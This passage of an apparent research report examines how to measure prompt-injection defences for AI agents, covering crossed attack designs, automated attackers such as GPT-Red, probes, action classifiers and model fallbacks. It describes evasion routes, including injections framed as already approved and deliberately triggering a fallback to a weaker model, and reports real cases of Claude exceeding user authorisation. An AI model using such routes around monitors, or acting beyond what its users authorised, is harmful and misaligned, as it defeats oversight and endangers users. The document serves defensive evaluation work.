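The identity of the undefended model can also be unclear. In the September 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.1, a separate classifier for dangerous cybersecurity content sent many requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 9.26% per attempt without probes, but this baseline mostly describes Opus 4.8, which served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is resistant,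 because the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most dangerous.

Settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default had changed. A crossed test needs the same settings and routing rules in all four cells.

### Bias from the source of the attacks

Attacks usually work best on the model they were developed against. In July, Anthropic listed a result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gray Swan's benchmark but warned that it was not comparable with the others, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. In September, Anthropic left out the older models that had been targets, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks that it could not otherwise have used.

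The exclusion makes comparisons between models fairer, but every remaining score is then for transferred attacks. Attackers working directly on any of these models would probably do better. Gray Swan reduces this gap by selecting attacks that worked on several models, but that selection favours general methods over ones that exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

A test of a defence compares only two systems, and the attacks are usually developed against one of them, so this source system can't be excluded from the comparison. Attacks developed against the undefended system make the defence look too good, and attacks developed against the defended system make it look too weak. The crossed design handles this bias by using each system as the source once.

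### GPT-Red as attacker, trainer and examiner

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack through self-play against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing valid failures, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and still completing their original tasks, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

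GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human contestants, which is good evidence that it was a strong attacker. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 before it began using GPT-Red's predecessors to train its products. The comparison with humans is less certain because OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or how much time each side had.

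By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A direct injection usually means one in the user's own message, as opposed to one in outside material. This training adapted the defender to the attacker, but OpenAI doesn't report training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 before measuring the 0.05%.

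GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist injections in general, or only to recognise the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write. An attacker with other methods could succeed far more often in the second case, but GPT-Red would score near zero in both. GPT-Red is therefore a poor choice for the final test, however strong it was before the training.

OpenAI measures GPT-Red's success in scenarios kept out of training. This guards against counting it as a success when the model has memorised particular files, web pages or goals and fails when they change. But the attacker is still the same, so if GPT-Red relies on a few methods, it will use them in new scenarios too, and a model trained on those methods will recognise them. Testing for general resistance requires a new attacker as well as new scenarios.

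Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to that. In July, Anthropic reported that the benchmark's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Training on GPT-Red's attacks therefore brought little visible improvement on this outside test, although on its own hardest benchmark for direct injections, OpenAI had reported a sixth as many failures as with its best model from four months earlier. The results show how much a claim of robustness can depend on who sets the test, but they don't contradict each other, because Gray Swan's injections are indirect and OpenAI had already used forerunners of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5.

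The same problem can affect added defences. OpenAI uses the attacks its automated attacker finds to improve monitoring and safety instructions as well as the browser agent. If developers tune a filter on one attacker's successes and then test it with that attacker, they will underestimate *d* and overrate the filter. If only the model was trained on those attacks, the developers will underestimate *u* instead and may conclude that the filter adds little. Testing with a second attacker that was not used in any training or tuning avoids both errors. Alternatively, the tester can train the original attacker further against each finished system, with the same budget for both.

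### The Progent test

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe ran three of the four cells of a crossed design. They tested Progent, a defence in which a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and how, and a fixed program checks every tool call against those rules. In the version they tested, the language model could also loosen the rules during a task, based on what the tools returned.

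Their adaptive attack targeted that step. The injection presented the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already approved, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the researchers paired the first eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo with every attacker's goal. The table gives success rates per combination of task and goal, averaged over three runs.

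| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. An attacker who knew about Progent could have used the standard attack, so the best available estimate of *d* is 4.2%.

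The researchers suggest that making the injection sound harmless to the rule-writing model may also have made it less forceful, so the agent may have been less likely to obey it. Running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, the missing fourth cell, would have helped to check this. A success rate of about 3% there would have meant that Progent stopped almost none of the attack's successes, while a rate of 20% would have meant that it stopped most of them.

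Narisetty and colleagues call the test "one small-scale data point" on a weak model. They tried a single template and did not optimise it. They ran neither a gradient attack nor an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed, which is an obvious way around this kind of defence. Progent's developers had used GPT-4o to write the rules, but Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model that ran the agent.

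The numbers of successes were also small. AgentDojo has five attacker goals for the workplace chat tasks, which makes 40 combinations per run, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is from about four successes to about two. The overall rates varied little between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the 4.2%. But the runs repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness set to its minimum, so their similar results are weak evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks.

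Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under standard attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. When an agent gets less done, injections may have fewer opportunities to succeed, so some of the reduction in attack success could come from lost ability.

The researchers investigated why every attack failed in the email and calendar tasks, even without Progent. They checked that injections reached the model and found that it could carry out three of the six malicious goals when asked directly. In the example they traced, the agent read the injection and went on answering the user's question. The agent was therefore resisting these attacks, at least for the goals it could carry out, and the researchers could learn nothing about Progent from these tasks.

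LaunchSafe builds its own products on defences like Progent, but the researchers claim only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat than filters.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the model version, settings, tools and routing rules, so that the defence under test is the only difference between the two systems.
2. Before starting, write down the number of attempts, the computing allowance, the feedback, the attacker's knowledge of the defence, the judge and the stopping rule.
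3. Choose an attacker that played no part in training the model or tuning the defence, and show that it can break some other current system.
4. Run separate campaigns against the undefended and defended systems with the same budget. Repeat each campaign several times from the beginning, because one search may simply be lucky.
5. If the best attack on the undefended system still succeeds almost never, strengthen the attacker and start again with both systems.
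6. Run both sets of attacks on both systems, using fresh runs. For a trained attacker, also use scenarios that it has not seen.
7. Publish all four cells. Subtract the best result on the defended system from the best on the undefended one, and calculate the uncertainty by scenario.
8. Run ordinary tasks on both systems without attacks, and record how many each completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much extra computing the defence needs.

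## What have on-and-off comparisons found on current models?

An on-and-off comparison runs the same test with a defence layer switched on and then off. Anthropic published an early example in November 2025 for a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards Anthropic had been using, and 1.4% with a new set. The old safeguards stopped one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the new ones stopped more than four in five. Anthropic has since run similar comparisons on models that resist far more attacks, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

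### The July 2026 results

For the launch of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested four models on coding, computer use and browsing. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's Shade attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario, with and without probes on the agent's tool results. In the browser test, each scenario received ten attempts, with no safeguards and then with auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that checks actions. One of the models, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it has some safeguards lifted and is available to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers.

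The table gives success rates per attempt, all with extended thinking.

| Test | Model | Layer off | Layer on | Relative reduction | Scenarios broken, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 71% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
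| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 54% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 35% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 44% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 99.7% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 100% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 100% | 9 → 0 of 129 |
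| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 100% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

Because of clustering, the scenario counts are a safer basis than the thousands of attempts for judging whether a difference is due to chance. Anthropic reports how many scenarios the attacker broke but not which ones changed when the layer was on. For Opus 5 in coding, the attacker broke 13 scenarios without probes and 4 with them. The change could range from nine scenarios improving and none getting worse, if all 4 were among the 13, to 13 improving and 4 getting worse, if none were. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to none 0.4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 4.9% of the time, so the improvement passes the usual 5% threshold either way.

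For Opus 4.8, the fall from 23 scenarios to 15 is statistically significant only if at least 13 of the 15 were among the 23. That much overlap is likely, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The evidence is stronger in a run without extended thinking, where the count fell from 38 to 26. Chance alone would produce such a fall less than 0.5% of the time, however many scenarios the two counts share.

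The other changes in coding could easily be chance. The attacker broke three more scenarios on Mythos 5 with probes on, but three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. In computer use, the number of scenarios broken never changed by more than one in the table. The 54% reduction for Opus 5 was a fall from 15 successes to 7, with only one scenario broken both with and without probes. In another Opus 5 run, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes on, which is one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

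The browser results are the clearest. Auto mode left no broken scenarios on Opus 5, so all 11 changes must have been improvements. That would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. On Sonnet 5, all nine changes would be improvements by chance 0.4% of the time.

The mislabelled "without thinking" runs give a rough idea of how much these counts vary, because Opus 5 was reasoning in both of its July runs. In coding, without probes, the attacker broke 8 scenarios in the mislabelled run and 13 in the run with extended thinking. If such similar settings can differ by five scenarios, a change of two or three after adding a layer is weak evidence that the layer had an effect.

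### What tests on more vulnerable models add

In coding, the relative reduction was almost the same for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But the probes prevented about 395 successes in 8,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and only about 30 on Opus 5. The Opus 5 result alone would be much weaker evidence that the probes work.

In coding, the probes removed about 70% of successful attacks on three of the four models. In computer use, they removed only 28% to 44% on the more vulnerable models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5), and the attacker broke about as many scenarios as without them. The probes therefore seem to delay attackers in computer use more than they block them. This weakness can't be seen in the Opus 5 results, where the apparent effect in computer use ranged from a 54% reduction to a slight increase, which is consistent both with probes that work well and with probes that do nothing.

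Tests on vulnerable models can also give a tighter estimate of the catch rate. Auto mode protected all 11 browser scenarios that the attacker had broken on Opus 5. With so few cases, a true catch rate as low as 76% would still produce this result 5% of the time. On Opus 4.8, auto mode protected at least 80 of 81 scenarios, and the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 94%.

The perfect score on Sonnet 5 is the least informative result. Without auto mode, the attacker succeeded in about 12 of 1,290 attempts, spread over nine scenarios, so most of those scenarios had only one success in ten attempts. In a second run without auto mode, the attacker would probably have failed every attempt in several of them.

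These estimates describe how auto mode performs against the attacks that beat each model. They apply to Opus 5 only if auto mode can stop the attacks that beat Opus 5 as easily as those that beat Opus 4.8. The coding result for Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume this. The attacker succeeded 36 times without the probes and 33 times with them. If the probes had prevented 70% of the 36 successes, only about 11 would have remained.

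### Which layer stopped the browser attacks

With auto mode on, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, and at least once in 11 scenarios. Some press coverage, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credited the zero rate to the model rather than to auto mode.

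The zero also doesn't show which part of auto mode stopped the attacks. Anthropic switched the probes and the action classifier on together, so either could have stopped nearly all of them alone. The two layers act at different points but may still fail on the same attacks. For example, an injection that looks like an ordinary part of the task could get past both. Running each layer alone would show how much they overlap.

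The published comparison doesn't include a run with probes alone, which would be the most useful run for customers. The test used Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, which always runs the probes. A customer deciding whether to turn on auto mode would therefore be choosing between probes alone and probes plus the classifier. The published comparison starts from a system with no safeguards, which no Cowork customer has, so the customer may gain much less than the results suggest.

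In September, Anthropic ran a newer version of the browser test with 110 scenarios and again ten attempts on each.

| Model | No safeguards | Auto mode | Scenarios broken, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 → 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 → 0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2 → 0 |

Auto mode's benefit is clear for the first three models. For Sonnet 5, chance alone would make both changes improvements half the time. Auto mode may stop attacks on Sonnet 5 just as well, but this test could hardly show it.

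### Why Opus 5's coding baseline rose

The success rate of attacks against Opus 5 without probes rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. Both tests used the same scenarios, and Anthropic describes the attacker as unchanged. Even in the least favourable case, where no scenario was broken in both months, chance would produce such a rise in broken scenarios only about 4% of the time.

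The September tests included one new element, a fallback (Anthropic's term) that routes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier that flags them is meant to stop people misusing the newest models for hacking. July's results for Opus 5 came from the model alone, but in September, Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests that received a valid response.

A simple calculation shows whether the fallback could explain the rise. In July, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% of the time against Opus 5. If each model kept its July rate, the combined rate would be

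0.57 × 7.03% + 0.43 × 0.56% = 4.2%

This estimate is higher than the observed 2.68%, so the fallback could account for the whole rise. The estimate may be too high, because the classifier does not divert requests at random and attacks may succeed less often than average in the scenarios it diverts. Some requests also received no valid response, which would have lowered the measured rate if Anthropic counted them as failed attacks.

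Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a more direct test because they are the same underlying model. In July, Mythos 5 ran without the fallback, and attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time. In September, Fable 5 ran with the fallback, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the Fable 5 requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.70% of the time, about 20 times as often as in July.

The test itself probably had not become harder. Sonnet 5 never fell back to another model, and attacks on it with thinking still succeeded about 0.3% of the time. That alone is weak evidence, because the two sets of Sonnet figures are so similar that Anthropic may have reused the July results. But Anthropic also reported a corrected run of Sonnet 5 without thinking, in which attacks succeeded only 0.15% of the time.

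The misuse classifier therefore very probably weakened another protection, the newer model's own resistance to injections. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the more resistant models in this test to the fallback, and says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The fallback also changed how much the probes appeared to add.

| System | Probes off | Probes on | Successes prevented per 8,000 attempts |
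|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no fallback (July) | 0.56% | 0.18% | about 30 |
| Opus 5, with fallback (September) | 2.68% | 0.39% | about 183 |
| Mythos 5, no fallback (July) | 0.45% | 0.41% | about 3 |
| Fable 5, with fallback (September) | 9.70% | 2.42% | about 582 |

If the probes did not change between July and September, they came to add about six times as much protection on Opus 5 because another safeguard, the fallback, had made the system easier to attack. The probes offset most of that effect, but with them on, the attack success rate was still twice as high with the fallback as without it.

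Testing one layer at a time would miss this interaction. An evaluator needs to run the same attacks four times, once for each combination of probes on or off and fallback on or off. Outside evaluators may be unable to do this because Anthropic now requires external tests to keep its blocking classifiers on, as part of stricter security rules for more capable models.

### How often requests fall back

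In June, Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rates in the injection tests are often much higher.

| Test in September | Model | Share that fell back |
|---|---|---|
| Shade coding test | Fable 5 | 99% |
| Shade coding test | Fable 5.1 | 95% |
| Shade coding test | Opus 5 | 57% |
| Stronger Shade coding test | Fable 5.1 | about 64% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5 | 60% |
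| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 23% |
| Shade computer-use test | Fable 5.1 | 10% |
| Browser test | Fable 5.1 | 11% to Opus 4.8, 5% to Opus 5 |

The June figure is based on sessions, while the test figures are based on requests, runs or attempts, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to show that these coding scenarios are unusual. Most sessions with Fable 5 never involve the older model, so the 9.70% success rate is a poor estimate of the risk in an ordinary session.

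It may be a better estimate for sessions under attack. When Gray Swan ran the stronger version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, the fallback rate for Fable 5.1 dropped from 95% to about 64%. Since only the attacks had changed, the drop suggests that the injected text helps determine whether a request falls back. If so, an attacker might include suspicious-looking material to trigger a fallback to the less resistant model, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

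### The claim that fallbacks do no harm on Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic says that fallbacks do not make its models less robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back (0.06%) and 4 of the 5,471 runs that the model answered itself (0.07%). For Fable 5, the rates were 1.13% with fallback and 1.43% without.

The Fable 5.1 comparison is too small to support a strong claim. One success in 1,653 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, which is four times the rate for direct answers. The two groups also contain different mixes of attacks. About half of the coding runs fell back to an older model, compared with fewer than 10% of those in computer use and tool use. But attackers had most of their success in computer use, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts, against 0.3% in coding. The runs that fell back therefore came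 largely from coding, where attacks seldom worked anyway, and this could hide any harm from the switch to an older model. The Fable 5 comparison has the same problem with its mix of attacks, although its higher success rates make it less vulnerable to chance.

Comparing runs within coding alone would be fairer, and rerunning the same attacks with the fallback off would be better still. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but these results can't replace that comparison because the benchmark's scenarios and attacks had changed as well.

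In the browser test, falling back to Opus 4.8 seems to make attacks more likely to succeed. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 20 were carried out on Opus 4.8, which handled only 11% of the 1,100 attempts. About 17% of attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with about 0.9% of those without one. The classifier may have diverted the strongest attacks to Opus 4.8, which could account for some of the difference. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The single attack that got past auto mode on Fable 5 also followed a fallback to Opus 4.8.

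Falling back to an older model should do little harm where the newer one is no more resistant. In July's browser test, attacks succeeded about as often against Mythos 5 (29.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (31.5%), so falling back to Opus 4.8 would have lowered resistance only slightly. In the coding test, however, the success rate was about 16 times as high on Opus 4.8 as on Mythos 5.

### Results against the stronger coding attacker

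Against the stronger version of Shade, every model's coding baseline was far from zero, and the probes lowered the success rate per attempt much more for some models than for others.

| Model | Probes off | Probes on | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
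| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant model without probes, but with probes on it did about as well as Fable 5.1. The baseline alone would therefore have overstated Sonnet 5's advantage for anyone choosing a model to use with probes.

Against the original attacker, the probes appeared to remove 71% of successful attacks on Sonnet 5, but this was a fall from about 24 successes to 7. Against the stronger attacker, successes fell by about 19%, from about 1,560 to 1,260. Because the attacks differ, the 71% figure may still be right for the original attacker, but it was a poor guide to how well the probes would work against the stronger one.

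One possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 and the probes stop the same attacks. If the model ignores obvious injections, those that still work will tend to be subtle, and the probes may miss them too. A model that also obeys obvious injections gives the probes more easy attacks to catch. A defence can therefore look excellent on a vulnerable model but add little to a resistant one, even though plenty of attacks succeed in both tests.

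The fallback is another possible explanation. Sonnet 5 did not fall back in the original coding test, but in the stronger test every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Its 77% reduction therefore measures how well the probes protect Opus 4.8. The fallback can't fully explain the results for Opus 5 and Fable 5, because some attacks succeeded against those models directly.

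### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but worsened for text that staff paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* includes pasted text among the topics on which developers may need to adjust their prompts.

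The probes inspect what an agent's tools return, but pasted text arrives in the user's own message. An on-and-off test of the probes would therefore probably show no benefit against pasted injections, however often the attacks succeeded. More attempts or a stronger attacker would not help, because the problem would be a gap in coverage rather than a floor effect. Tests of this route should use a defence that reads user messages, such as an input filter.

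Requests to Opus 5.5 could also fall back to an older model more often. Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false positives. If flagged requests go to an older model, as they did for Opus 5, a more cautious classifier will send more harmless requests there. A test of Opus 5.5 alone would miss any resulting loss of resistance to injections.

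Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are convenient for measuring that loss. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable to prevent misuse. Running identical injections on both in the same week would avoid the two-month gap in the comparison of Mythos 5 with Fable 5.

### What system prompts add

In Anthropic's election tests, Opus 5 did equally well without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the consumer chat service, with its default system prompt. Results for other models vary a little more, but tests using single harmful requests still leave little room to measure a difference. In July, Anthropic found that Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.33% of 300 requests without the system prompt and 100% with it, a difference of two requests. The other models it tested in both settings scored 100% each time.

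The longer conversations are more useful because the models sometimes fail in them. They come from 12 scenarios, each run ten times. The last row comes from Anthropic's September tests. The score without a system prompt is for Mythos 5.1, and the claude.ai score is for Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model.

| Model | Appropriate responses, no system prompt | Appropriate responses, claude.ai | Difference, with approximate margin |
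|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 90% ± 4 | 93% ± 3 | +3 ± 5 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 91% ± 4 | 87% ± 4 | −4 ± 6 points |
| Fable 5 | 88% ± 6 | 91% ± 5 | +3 ± 8 points |
| Opus 5 | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 | 0 ± 6 points |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 | −2 ± 8 points |

The margin on a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For Sonnet 5, that is the square root of 16 + 16, or about 6 points. None of the five differences exceeds its margin, so the fall for Sonnet 5 isn't good evidence of harm, nor are the rises for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 good evidence of benefit.

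Together, though, the five comparisons are more informative than any one of them. The average difference is zero, with a margin of about 3 points if the errors are independent. Without a system prompt, the models failed about 10% of the time, so a prompt that halved their failures would have added about 5 points. An average effect that large looks unlikely. The true margin is probably wider than 3 points, because the comparisons share the same 12 scenarios and a different 12 might give other results. Scores also shift between cards, as when the claude.ai score for Fable 5 rose from 91% in July to 93% in September after what Anthropic calls routine updates to the evaluation.

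System prompts can have larger effects on other subjects. Anthropic says that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests in its wider tests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The 34-point gain for Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm is another example. The low baseline there left room for improvement, but so did the baseline in the election conversations. The difference may depend on how directly the prompt addresses each subject. Removing only the relevant instructions would test that.

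## Can a defence be tested on a deliberately weakened model?

If a model stops nearly every attack, a tester can test the defence on a weaker model. Many attacks then succeed without the defence, so a comparison that would take tens of thousands of attempts on a resistant model may take a few hundred. The four main ways to do this, from least to most artificial, are to use an older or smaller model, use a helpful-only model (a version with reduced training to refuse harmful requests), train a model to obey injected instructions, or leave out the model and feed bad inputs or actions straight to the defence.

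All four solve the shortage of successful attacks. But most attacks that beat a weak model would fail against a strong one even without the defence, so the defence may be catching attacks it doesn't need to catch.

### The two factors in a successful attack

For a filter that either blocks an attack or lets it through unchanged,

P(attack succeeds) = P(model fails) × P(defence misses, given that the model fails)

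The first factor is the baseline, and the second is the share of residual attacks that the defence misses (one minus its catch rate on them). Weakening the model raises the baseline so that the tester can measure this share, but the measurement then applies to a different set of attacks.

Suppose a filter misses 5% of 10,000 attacks. Half of the attacks succeed against a weak model, but only ten succeed against a strong one, and the filter misses six of those ten.

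| | Attacks that beat the model | Missed by the filter | Catch rate | Success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5,000 | 250 | 95% | 2.5% |
| Strong model | 10 | 6 | 40% | 0.06% |

A tester who had only the weak model's results would multiply the strong model's baseline of 0.1% by a 5% miss rate and predict a success rate of 0.005%. The true rate is 12 times higher. The filter's overall score doesn't reveal this error, because the ten attacks are such a small part of the collection that the filter could miss all of them and still catch 95% of the total.

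Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that shows how much overlap this takes. If two layers fail on the same inputs with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation in the example is small (ρ = 0.08) and easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal when one layer rarely fails.

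### The planted-command study

A similar correlation has almost no effect when the first layer is weak. In a study that Anthropic reported when it made auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them.

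| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 88% of the commands that testers had approved, nearly the same as its overall rate. This is weak evidence that it works just as well on whatever gets past the first layer, because testers approved 86% of all the commands, so the rate for approved commands could not have been much lower than the overall rate. Even if testers had approved every command that auto mode missed, it would still have blocked 87% of the approved ones.

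The correlation between the testers' failures and auto mode's was about 0.09. With that correlation, 110 commands got past both, instead of the 100 expected by chance, whereas a slightly smaller correlation in the invented example multiplied the success rate by 12.

The study is good evidence that auto mode catches blatantly dangerous commands far more reliably than people clicking through prompts. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. However, no agent chose these commands, so the study doesn't measure what auto mode adds to a model that would rarely propose them.

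### When a model and a filter miss the same attacks

A model and a filter may rely on the same clues, such as blunt commands, and so miss the same disguised attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found a simpler cause of shared failures: some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. In their main test, this difference explained about 71% of the correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding pairs with the strongest safeguard.

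The opposite can happen too. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest in which 839 participants wrote emails designed to make an AI assistant send an unauthorised message. The assistant ran on one of two fairly small models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. The organisers recorded whether each email triggered the assistant's sending tool even when a defence had detected the attack, so the data show both factors separately. These are the figures for the first phase:

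| | Emails the assistant retrieved | Triggered the tool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 183,000 | 34,000 | 19% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 7,200 | 4% |

The defences detected about half of all retrieved emails but 83% of those that triggered the tool. If detection had been unrelated to success, 5.6% of emails would have triggered the tool undetected, but only 2.0% did. Disguising an attack well enough to escape detection evidently made it less likely to work.

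Some of this gap may come from how the contest was run. Undetected emails probably included trial messages that were never going to work. One of the defences, spotlighting, detects nothing, so emails sent against it alone would have counted as undetected.

The result may also depend on the models being weak. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that attacks giving direct instructions worked on Phi-3, while GPT-4o-mini had to be misled by text that seemed to be part of the user's task. If a newer model ignores direct instructions from attackers, a filter that caught 83% of the attacks that succeeded against these two models could do much worse on the disguised attacks that still work.

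The dataset could help to test whether detection gets harder as the model gets stronger. When the researchers later replayed the attacks on newer models, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. They report the detectors' catch rates only for attacks that triggered the tool in the contest. The comparison would need the same rates for the attacks that beat GPT-4o and for those that beat GPT-5.

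Anthropic's action classifier for auto mode did have a lower catch rate on real failures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Claude's own judgement had already failed to stop the real actions, which makes them a kind of residual set. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something earlier in the session for the user's consent. Claude may have made the same mistake when it chose the action.

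The sample of real actions is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is wide, from about 8% to 30%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two sets contain different kinds of action, and nobody had attacked the agent in the real cases, so the gap does not show how well the classifier would perform on injections.

Giving two layers different information makes them less likely to fail together, though it doesn't make them fully independent. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent may still get past the classifier, because the resulting action can look reasonable.

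### Older and smaller models

The least artificial option is a model that someone has deployed, such as the previous version of the one under test. Many benchmarks make it easy to test such a model. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, which tests injections against coding agents, includes a protective system prompt that the tester can switch off with one setting. With the prompt on, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 68.6% of 35 injections and the newer Sonnet 4.6 resisted 88.6%. Inspect Evals has not published results with the prompt off, so these figures don't show what the prompt contributed.

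The attacks that beat a newer model are not always a subset of those that beat an older one. Sonnet 4 resisted all 15 injections placed in README and configuration files. One README injection and one configuration file injection succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, accounting for two of its four failures. With so few cases this may be chance, but a tester who keeps only the attacks that beat the older model could discard some that matter for the newer one.

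Small models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with attacks. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran 13 office and industrial tasks on two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of tasks even without an attack. When a fixed rule blocked such actions, it completed 71% of its tasks, up from 50%. The larger model took no unauthorised actions without an attack and completed 99% of its tasks with or without the rule, so the improvement on the smaller model would not carry over.

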